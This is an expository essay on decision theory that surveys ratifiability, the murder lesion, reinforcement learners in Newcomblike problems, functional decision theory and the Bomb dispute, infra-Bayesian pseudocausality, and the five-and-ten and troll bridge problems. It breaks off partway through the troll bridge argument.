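In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that an agent who can randomise always has a ratifiable option, provided that randomising carries no penalty and is not evidence of anything beyond the acts it may produce. The proof uses the same fixed-point theorem that establishes equilibria in games. Halpern shows why the second condition matters with an example in which a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, one red and one blue, it expects the agent to leave. Choosing between the boxes with equal probability is then the only ratifiable option.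 But suppose that the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees that the agent will randomise. After deciding to randomise, she would prefer to take the red box, and after deciding on either box, she would prefer the other, so no option is ratifiable. A small penalty for randomising has a similar effect.

Harper called cases without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and was content for decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Halpern doesn't think it pathological to penalise randomising, since randomising takes mental effort. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no choice is ratifiable may as well ignore the ratifiability test and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

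A ratifiable option can also be a bad one. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* adapts an example from Skyrms. An agent may open a black box or a white one. If a near-perfect predictor foresaw black, it put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black. If it foresaw white, it put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white. Neither choice is ratifiable. The agent is then given a third option, which is to open neither box and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw this, it left both boxes empty. The third option is ratifiable because an agent who has chosen it expects to find nothing in either box. It is the only ratifiable option, even though opening either box would almost certainly bring at least a dollar.

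Schwarz's remedy is to count being undecided as an option. If the predictor foresees only the agent's leanings, a second option is then ratifiable: opening the white box with a probability of about 99.9% and the black box otherwise, which is worth about $999. An agent who plans to open the black box but opens the white one by mistake 1% of the time would average more, about $10,000, if the predictor foresees only her plan.

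### The Murder Lesion

Slips help the agent in Death in Damascus, but they are the danger in a problem the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, where wanting to act is a sign that the agent's hand will tremble. Joyce (2009) gives a version with numbers in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. An agent is aiming a gun at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. In the agent's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion. Everyone with the lesion would miss, and 70% of them shoot. People without it never miss, but only 10% of them shoot.

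Overall, 28% of people shoot. Three-quarters of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with an eighth of those who refrain. These figures give three estimates of the value of shooting.

| The agent supposes that | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| She has not yet chosen | 0.30 | 4 |
| She has chosen to shoot | 0.75 | −5 |
| She has chosen to refrain | 0.125 | 7.5 |

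Egan argued that CDT wrongly recommends shooting, because it relies on the first line, and that only refraining is rational. But refraining isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who has decided to refrain has good evidence that her hand is steady.

The link between the tremor and the decision causes the problem. If 30% of people missed but were no more likely than others to shoot, shooting would be worth 4 on every line and would be ratifiable. With the link, shooting is ratifiable only if at most 1/8 of the population has the lesion, and refraining only if at least 3/4 does. Unlike in Damascus, tossing a coin does not help. The coin has no connection with the lesion, so an agent who decides to toss one still puts the chance of a lesion at 30%. Shooting outright is then worth 4, and a fair toss only 2.

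Joyce denies both of Egan's claims. He holds that CDT determines how an agent should evaluate her acts at each moment, but that she should act on the evaluation only when it reflects all the relevant evidence available to her, including evidence about what she is likely to do. At the start she thinks she will probably refrain, and shooting looks better. Noticing this should raise her probability that she will shoot, and therefore her probability that she has the lesion, so the value of shooting falls. The process ends when the probability of a lesion reaches 1/2. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may rationally do either.

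Joyce describes two ways for the agent to deliberate. She ends up 40% likely to shoot if she holds fixed how strongly the lesion affects behaviour, and 60% likely if she holds fixed what shooting indicates about the lesion. Joyce prefers the first but admits he has no principled argument against the second.

Joyce permits shooting, so his answer will not satisfy anyone who shares Egan's conviction that it is wrong. Schwarz accepts the general picture of deliberation but asks why learning that an act looks better should make an agent only slightly more confident that she will do it. He also points out that the result can depend on how confident she was at the start. Armendt has argued, in work that Huttegger cites, that an agent may rationally stop deliberating early if the burden of deliberating or other constraints require it. An agent who has to decide at once may then act on the first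 line of the table. Joyce's answer seems the most defensible for somebody with time to think, but it explains why Egan's case is hard without settling what the agent should do.

### What learning agents settle on

The same test predicts how some computer programs behave when they learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. The learners estimate the reward from each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes explore. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy is ratifiable. If an act outside the policy brought a higher reward while the learner was following that policy, exploration would eventually reveal this, and the learner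 would change its behaviour.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows how often the agent takes one box, but not what it will do this time. Suppose a learner takes one box 95% of the time and explores by taking both 5% of the time. It earns 9.5 on average when it takes one box and 14.5 when it takes both, so it switches to taking both. Once it takes both boxes 95% of the time, it averages 0.5 from one box and 5.5 from both. Taking both still looks better by 5, so the learner stays there. It now earns 5.25 per round, compared with 9.75 before it switched.

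Exploration causes this loss because it shows the learner what it would gain by departing from its policy while the predictor still expects it to follow that policy. A learner that never tries taking both boxes can keep taking one forever. Bell and colleagues call a policy weakly ratifiable if all the acts it uses are equally good, so any policy that uses only one act is weakly ratifiable.

The result would also change if the predictor foresaw the exploratory acts themselves. The learner would then find the opaque box empty whenever it tried taking both, and would learn to take only that box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. They consider their own version more realistic for software, because someone who can read a program may learn its probabilities without being able to foresee each random draw.

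A self-driving car is a practical example. If it chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers would not know which to expect, and careful driving would look good. But once many cars are known to be careful, people cut in front of them. The experiment would miss this effect because it only measures careful driving when other drivers don't know to expect it.

Ratifiable policies can be good. In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to go to each city half the time, and it is also the only ratifiable one. But a learner can never settle on this policy if it always favours the act with the highest estimated value, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration. Learners that follow the logit rule and gradually become more precise can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, dying in Damascus 0 and surviving 10.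 The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learners reliably found it if their precision increased slowly enough.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change smoothly with the policy, but some learners cannot reach one. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which only an even mixture is ratifiable, and proved that a logit learner almost surely never settles. When its policy is near the even mixture, learning moves it further away. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win earns 1, their learners kept switching between acts, and each cycle took longer than the one before. They suspect that the switching never ends but have not proved it.

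Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected value among those they consider. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that also evaluates policies, judging each by its worst result across the models the agent cannot rule out. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold 10 and 1, and the predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box. With accuracy α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy is therefore worth

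10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues present this as a success for their decision theory, but the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that evaluated policies with the same formula would have chosen the same way.

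## Transparent boxes, the desert hitchhiker and the bomb

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the agent has to act before she learns the prediction. If she learns it first, she makes the same choice whether she follows CDT or EDT, and she tends to do badly.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full.

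If she sees both boxes full, taking both brings her $1,001,000 and taking only the second brings $1,000,000, so CDT recommends taking both. EDT now recommends this too, because her act is no longer evidence about something she can already see. The predictor can work this out, so followers of either theory usually find the second box empty.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep the money. If she knows in the desert that she will keep it, she can't promise sincerely, and the driver will probably leave her to die.

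Yudkowsky and Soares treat death as a loss of $1,000,000. The hitchhiker then gets −$1,000 if she is rescued and pays, $0 if she is rescued and doesn't pay, and −$1,000,000 if the driver leaves her. Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes. Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem but take both boxes in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the threat of death and the thought of betraying a rescuer influence people's intuitions about the hitchhiker.

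The philosopher William MacAskill devised the third problem, Bomb, for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She learns from a note that it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her again. Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100.

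### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to ask which output of her decision procedure, rather than which single act, would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If we imagine one calculator working properly and giving a different answer, we have to imagine the other giving that answer too. Similarly, when an agent who follows FDT imagines choosing differently, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw the different choice.

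FDT also treats observations differently. Followers of CDT and EDT who see a full box rule out every case in which it is empty. A follower of FDT uses the observation only to identify the question her procedure is answering, which is what to do on seeing a full box. She then compares the possible answers as they looked before the prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate and she would take both boxes whenever the second is empty, the two answers are worth:

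- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore takes one box, although she can see the million.

| Problem | What the agent sees | CDT and EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Both boxes full | Take both | Take one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She has reached the city | Keep the $1,000 | Pay |
| Bomb | A bomb in Left | Take Right | Take Left |

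Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the prediction. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, as long as the predictor knew she would wear it. Blindfolded, she would take one box and expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she could see the contents. It is odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend paying to avoid true and free information.

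The argument from commitment appeals to many people who have never heard of FDT. Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class relied on EDT. Many instead argued that committing to one box makes the million likely to be there, and after some discussion they agreed that this also supports taking one box when both are transparent.

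*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) explains the disagreement with an imagined experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million. Both results are correct, so the disagreement is about which should guide a choice.

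Few academic decision theorists accept FDT, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog notes in an essay also titled *Functional Decision Theory*. One difficulty is that applying the theory requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for doing this, and assume that the agent knows which facts depend on the output of her procedure.

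MacAskill argues that without such a method FDT is only a "promissory note". A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Even if its predictions were very accurate, it would not be running anything like the agent's procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign on positive numbers and none on negative ones. Whether it computes the same sums as an ordinary calculator depends on what the minus sign means to its users.

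### Seeing what a perfect predictor rules out

If the predictor is perfect, an agent can see a full box only if she will take one box. Suppose that before seeing the boxes, she thinks she is equally likely to take one or both if she finds them full. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| | Perfect predictor | Predictor wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She sees a full box and takes one | 50% | 49.5% |
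| She sees a full box and takes both | 0 | 0.5% |
| She sees an empty box | 50% | 50% |

With a perfect predictor, the value of taking both boxes after seeing the million is undefined under EDT, as it is for any act an agent is certain not to do. An agent who is certain she would take both boxes has a further problem. She gives probability zero to seeing the million, so she cannot update on it in the usual way if she does see it.

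With an error rate of 1%, taking both boxes after seeing the million has a defined value, $1,001,000. The value is the same at any error rate above zero. An agent who updates on what she sees therefore takes both boxes, and the errors change her calculation only by making this value defined.

Errors do change the average results of the two plans. If the predictor is wrong with probability e, planning to take one box from a full pair is worth 1,000,000(1 − e) + 1,000e, and planning to take both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000e.

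| Error rate | Plan to take one box | Plan to take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 10% | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |

Planning to take one box is better unless the predictor is almost as unreliable as a coin toss. But the errors have to be the predictor's. If the agent sometimes takes both boxes by accident and the predictor foresees every slip, she still never takes both when the second is full.

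If the predictor is perfect, an agent facing the transparent boxes can't see the million and then follow CDT's advice, whereas an agent in Bomb can't see the bomb and then follow FDT's. Almost everybody who plans to take one box, or to pay the driver, reaches the situation in which the plan costs them money, but almost nobody who plans to take Left ever sees a bomb.

### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning agents, treats errors as a condition for solving some of these problems. An infra-Bayesian agent, like the one that Aryal and colleagues built, judges each policy by its worst result. The theory can represent a predictor as a set of environments, one for each possible prediction. If the agent's act contradicts the prediction, the environment gives an infinite reward. This reward never affects a choice based on the worst result, so the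 agent in effect ignores the contradictory cases.

This works in the original Newcomb's problem. The worst result of taking one box is $1,000,000 and the worst result of taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one. The same reasoning fails when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect.

| Policy on seeing both boxes full | Payoff if predicted to take one | Payoff if predicted to take both | Worst result |
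|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem is in the third column, where the agent is predicted to take both boxes and the second box is therefore empty. An agent that would take only one box if it saw both full never sees both full, so it cannot show that the prediction was wrong. It gets $1,000 and has no reason to prefer either policy.

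Pseudocausality rules out such cases. Informally, it requires that a wrongly predicted agent have some chance of reaching the situation in which the prediction was wrong. The hitchhiker's problem with a perfect lie detector also violates this condition, because the agent has to consider an environment in which the driver takes an honest hitchhiker for a liar, and that hitchhiker never reaches the cash machine where she would have paid.

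Occasional errors restore the condition. Suppose that 1% of the time the second box is full even though the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. An agent that takes one box when both are full then has a 1% chance of contradicting that prediction. Since 1% of an infinite reward is still infinite, the agent can ignore the environment with that prediction. The worst results become $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If the theory uses a finite reward instead, the agent needs a substantial chance of reaching the situation, not just a positive one.

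Kosoy is inclined to think that we shouldn't expect an agent to solve the transparent problem with a perfect predictor. A learner that observes something impossible under one of its hypotheses must discard that hypothesis and act on the others. If it kept following the best plan for the discarded hypothesis, it would be ignoring the evidence that learning depends on. Kosoy accepts that an agent should sometimes follow the plan it would have chosen in advance, but thinks this can be taken too far. Any decision rule does well in some problem, even the rule of choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, so a fair comparison of rules has to exclude some problems. Kosoy suggests excluding those that violate pseudocausality, because a learner cannot learn to solve them.

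Critics object that the infinite reward is artificial, because whoever sets up the problem uses it to mark the cases the agent should ignore, and so builds in the theory's answer. Kosoy replies that newer versions of the theory don't need the infinite reward, and that the theory's main achievement is a proof that an infra-Bayesian learner approaches the best possible reward in repeated problems that satisfy pseudocausality. Another objection is that a good learner ought to solve the transparent problem however hard it is. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible, but has also conceded that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for a later variant of the theory, in which the agent would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the problem. The argument about learning is a reason to excuse an agent for failing when the predictor is perfect, but it doesn't show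 that taking both boxes is right.

Aryal and colleagues did not test any of this with their 2026 agent, the first working one of its kind. They tried it on the original Newcomb's problem and report that the same approach behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, in a version of that problem with unequal payoffs, and in a coordination game, but they report no test with transparent boxes. In all the problems they used, the agent acts without first observing anything about the prediction, so it always reaches the decision, even when it has been predicted wrongly. Their program is also limited to problems whose states don't change, and they leave planning over several steps for future work.

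### When the agent may be the simulation

An agent who sees a full box may also be wrong about whether she is the person who will receive the money. The statistician Radford Neal considers this possibility for the original problem, with an opaque box, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He argues that a predictor who sorts people by traits such as religion or reading habits could realistically be right 80% of the time, and that people should then take both boxes. But he thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a mind works, not on what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was a simulation.

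A participant who knows that the predictor works in this way should therefore give a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. If she is real, it loses $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

so even CDT recommends it. Neal assumes here that the simulated participant cares about what happens to the real one. If she cared only about herself, her choice would matter to her only if she was real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

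A predictor whose simulations are unreliable may run several of them. Suppose it runs three and fills the opaque box if at least two take one box. The real participant and the simulations each take one box with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the box is full is then

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant's average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). The slope of this payoff is

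6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000,

which is zero at the best value, p ≈ 0.99983. Taking both boxes about once in 6,000 tries is therefore better than always taking one, but only by eight cents.

The gain comes from the majority vote. A single simulation that takes both boxes makes no difference if the other two take one, while the real participant gains $1,000 whenever she takes both and the box is full. With only one simulation, the best plan is to always take one box. The participants also have no reason to abandon the mixture. Each has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000, and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. At p ≈ 0.99983, taking one box and taking both have the same expected payoff.

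The benefit is larger if the prize is smaller. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, the best plan would be to take both boxes about 1.7% of the time, for an average gain of $8.43.

Slips can have the same effect as deliberate randomising, as they did for the absent-minded driver. Someone who plans to take one box but accidentally takes both once in 6,000 tries also gains an average of eight cents per try in the original version, if her slips and those of the simulations are independent. If she and the simulations all slip together, she loses $999,000 each time it happens, or about $167 per try on average.

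### The dispute over Bomb

MacAskill objects to taking Left mainly because it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will bring her should take the act with the best result. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means a painful death and Right costs $100, yet under FDT she should take Left. MacAskill points out that a similar principle for near-certainty would lead to the same objection, even if no careful reasoner is ever completely certain of such facts.

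*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that somebody who takes Left almost never faces this choice. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, the predictor foresees Left, there is no bomb, and she keeps her $100. On this view, it is a mistake to judge the policy only by the one case in which the predictor fails.

The averages in that defence are correct, but they depend heavily on the error rate. Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million and would take Left, which is free, if she saw no bomb in it. The policies then have these average costs.

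| Predictor's error rate | Take Left despite a bomb | Take Right if there is a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 cent | $100 |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | Practically nothing | $100 |

FDT therefore recommends Right if the predictor errs more than about once in 100,000 cases. It also recommends Right if the agent thought beforehand that the predictor had more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of having simply tossed a coin. Most real people should have at least that much doubt about a story like this. The theories disagree only if the agent is almost completely sure of the predictor's accuracy, even though she can see that taking Left would make this one of its extremely rare mistakes.

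The table also assumes that the simulated agent saw a bomb, which MacAskill's description leaves open. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box instead, the best plan would be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it has a bomb. The predictor would then predict Left and leave out the bomb, and the agent would pay $100 only if it made a mistake. In that case FDT, like CDT, would recommend taking Right to somebody who sees a bomb.

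Some defenders of Left reply, much as Neal does, that an agent who sees a bomb can't be sure that she is real. Either choice can then be stable, depending on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the real agent safe. If she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, and taking Left would save $100 if she is the simulation but kill her if she is real. This reply doesn't apply to MacAskill's agent, who is certain that she will burn if she takes Left.

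Schwarz makes a similar objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, with an example about blackmail. An agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who will pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the agent has already received the threat and can't change that.

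In the comments below Schwarz's essay, a reader objected that FDT's advice depends on the blackmailer's errors. Suppose ruin costs $100,000. With probability u the blackmailer threatens everybody, and otherwise he threatens only people who would pay. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs $100,000u on average, so FDT recommends paying if u is above 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that FDT may recommend paying a fallible blackmailer, but answered that it would still recommend refusing a more reliable one. Another reader pointed out that a follower of FDT needs to know why a predictor makes mistakes as well as how often, whereas a follower of CDT can ignore how the predictor works.

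Schwarz concedes that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test would compare how agents do once they are in a decision problem, however they got there. By that test, followers of CDT usually do better, because an agent who can see inside the boxes gets more by taking both, whether the second is full or empty. Schwarz admits he cannot prove his test is the right one. He adds that an engineer could get many of FDT's advantages by building a follower of CDT who cares about other people or is too proud to give in to threats.

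The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes reading theories like FDT as theories of commitment. This seems the most promising way to settle it. As in the original Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can accept all the calculations about which policy is best before the prediction, but those calculations give no separate reason to take Left once the bomb is there and the agent can still choose. An agent that could bind itself in advance should do so, and would then have no choice to make when it saw the bomb.

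Slips strengthen the case for both sides of the dispute. An agent who plans to take Right nearly always faces a bomb, so if her hand goes to the wrong box once in 100,000 tries, the plan costs her another $100 on average. An agent who plans to take Left nearly always finds no bomb there, and the same slip costs her a tenth of a cent on average. (This assumes that the predictor foresees only her plan, not her slips.) But if she sees a bomb, her chance of survival is 99.999% if she reaches for Right and 0.001% if she reaches for Left.

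## The five-and-ten problem and the troll bridge

An agent can also predict itself by reading its own source code. This can mislead it even in a very easy problem. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent, which cares only about money, can take one of them.

Suppose the agent is a program that is given the rules of the problem and its own code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none before its time runs out, it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this program to introduce the five-and-ten problem. With enough time to search, the program always takes the $5, even though the $10 is obviously worth more.

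The problem arises because, in logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent doesn't take the $10, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". Such a statement is a spurious counterfactual when an agent uses it to judge what an action would lead to.

### Löb's theorem

The agent can prove one of these statements because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is

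□(□P → P) → □P.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks. The formula □P → P only expresses trust in the system's own proofs, and one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every P. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. If P is "0 = 1", for example, a consistent system cannot prove that it will never prove P. (This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.)

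In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
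5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and the agent never believes anything false. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's own choice keeps the statement true.

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that proofs like this could mislead an agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012), then gave a concrete case. UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that recommends whatever would have seemed wisest in advance. Slepnev's agent checks proofs supplied by another program, which searches only for a proof that the worse act is best. The program finds a valid one, so the agent takes the worse act.

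A designer could cause the same failure by accident. If calculating the payoff of the better act takes many steps, the honest proof becomes longer, but the spurious proof doesn't because it skips that calculation. An agent that looks for short proofs first may therefore find the spurious proof before the honest one.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out when this happens for a simple type of agent. The agent can check whether any statement is provable, and for each act it goes through the possible payoffs until it finds one it can prove. Suppose it first checks whether the $10 bill pays 0 and whether the $5 bill pays 5. If it could prove that it will not take the $10, it could also prove that the $10 pays 0, so it would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it will not take the $10, and it takes the $5. If it first checks whether the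 $10 bill pays 10, this argument fails and it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that checking the highest possible payoff first for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best act in every problem of this kind.

Agents that don't compare acts escape the problem. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* gives the example of a satisficer, which takes any act it can prove is good enough. If it requires at least $7, it will not take the $5, because it would first have to prove "if I take the $5 I get at least $7", which would be false if it took the $5. But an agent that gives up a fallback option only for something provably better has to compare two acts, and can go wrong in the same way.

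### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that real agents are not safe just because they are never completely certain what they will do. A little uncertainty makes the value of the other act defined, but it doesn't make that value reasonable. Suppose an agent always takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that such damage costs it $8 on average in other ways. Its slips are evidence only about what happens to damaged agents, so it calculates the expected value of taking the $10 as $2 and keeps taking the $5.

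The usual remedies therefore make the untaken act part of the agent's plan. *Troll Bridge*, an essay on a problem that Sam Eisenstat discovered, presents them as a series of rules, each a small change from the one before.

| Rule | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| If you can prove that you will not take an act, take it | If the axioms are sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so it cannot use one to dismiss an act |
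| If you give an act probability zero, take it | Every act keeps a positive probability, so its conditional expected value is defined |
| If you give an act a probability below ε, take it | No act becomes so rare that the agent has no experience of it |
| With probability ε, take an act at random | In repeated problems, the agent gathers evidence about every act |

The rule in the top row is the chicken rule, named after the game of chicken. Vladimir Nesov suggested it, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) shows how it works in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's own program. From the rules of the problem alone, the agent can prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. If it could also prove that taking one box brings $42, the two payoffs for one box would contradict each other, and it could prove that it will not take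 one box. Under the chicken rule it would then take one box, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, so the agent proves only the right payoffs and takes one box.

A sound agent never has to carry out the chicken rule, because having the rule in its code is enough to prevent the misleading proof. Having the agent first look for a proof that some act brings the highest possible payoff has the same effect. If the agent could prove that it will not take an act, it could also prove that the act brings the highest possible payoff, and so it would take the act. Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself.

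The two rules in the middle of the table adapt the idea to an agent that works with probabilities. The rule with a threshold of ε also makes it hard for the agent to predict itself, because the agent takes the $5 whenever it becomes too sure that it will take the $10. Random exploration has the same effect but uses an outside source of randomness, such as dice. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds. An agent that explores in 5% of rounds, tossing a coin to choose between the two bills, takes the $5 in 2.5% of rounds and averages $9.875, so the protection costs it an average of 12.5 cents per round.

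Randomness is less useful when the problem contains a copy of the agent. Slepnev notes that unless the copies share their random source, the agent ends up reasoning much like a follower of CDT. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem plans to take both boxes, and that it and the copy inside the predictor each slip 1% of the time, independently. When the agent takes one box by accident, it finds the million only 1% of the time. Taking one box is therefore worth $10,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent keeps to its plan. With the chicken rule, the agent takes one box without any assumption about how slips are related.

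### The troll bridge

The same rules leave agents open to another argument from Löb's theorem. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge while the agent is on it, but only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. What counts as a bad reason depends on how the agent makes decisions.

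For an agent that relies on proofs, a bad reason is faulty logic. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea. Mathematicians are confident that arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if there is a tie. Let B be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows.

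1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a better payoff for crossing than −10. So it has also proved, say, "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
3. Since the agent does cross, arithmetic can prove that it crosses, by tracing its program. Arithmetic therefore proves that the payoff is both −10 and 10, and is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
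5. So if B is provable, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.
7. The agent can prove that staying is worth 0 and that crossing is worth −10, so it stays.

An agent that acts only on proof has some reason not to cross, because it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Strangely, though, the agent is certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, rather than just unsure.

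*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents Eisenstat's original problem, which has no troll. One act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other pays 5. The essay locates the fault in the step from the agent's act back to the proof that must have caused it. This step is logically valid, but someone who asks what would happen if she crossed a bridge normally holds fixed whatever led to her decision and changes only what follows from it. Causal models do this by cutting the links between an act and its causes, but when the essay was written, nobody had a good equivalent for purely logical facts.

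An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, since it can treat inconsistency as a small risk. Suppose it assigns probability zero to anything it can refute and probability one to anything it can prove. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays if it assigns probability zero to staying, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected value, again staying if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

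1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability zero.
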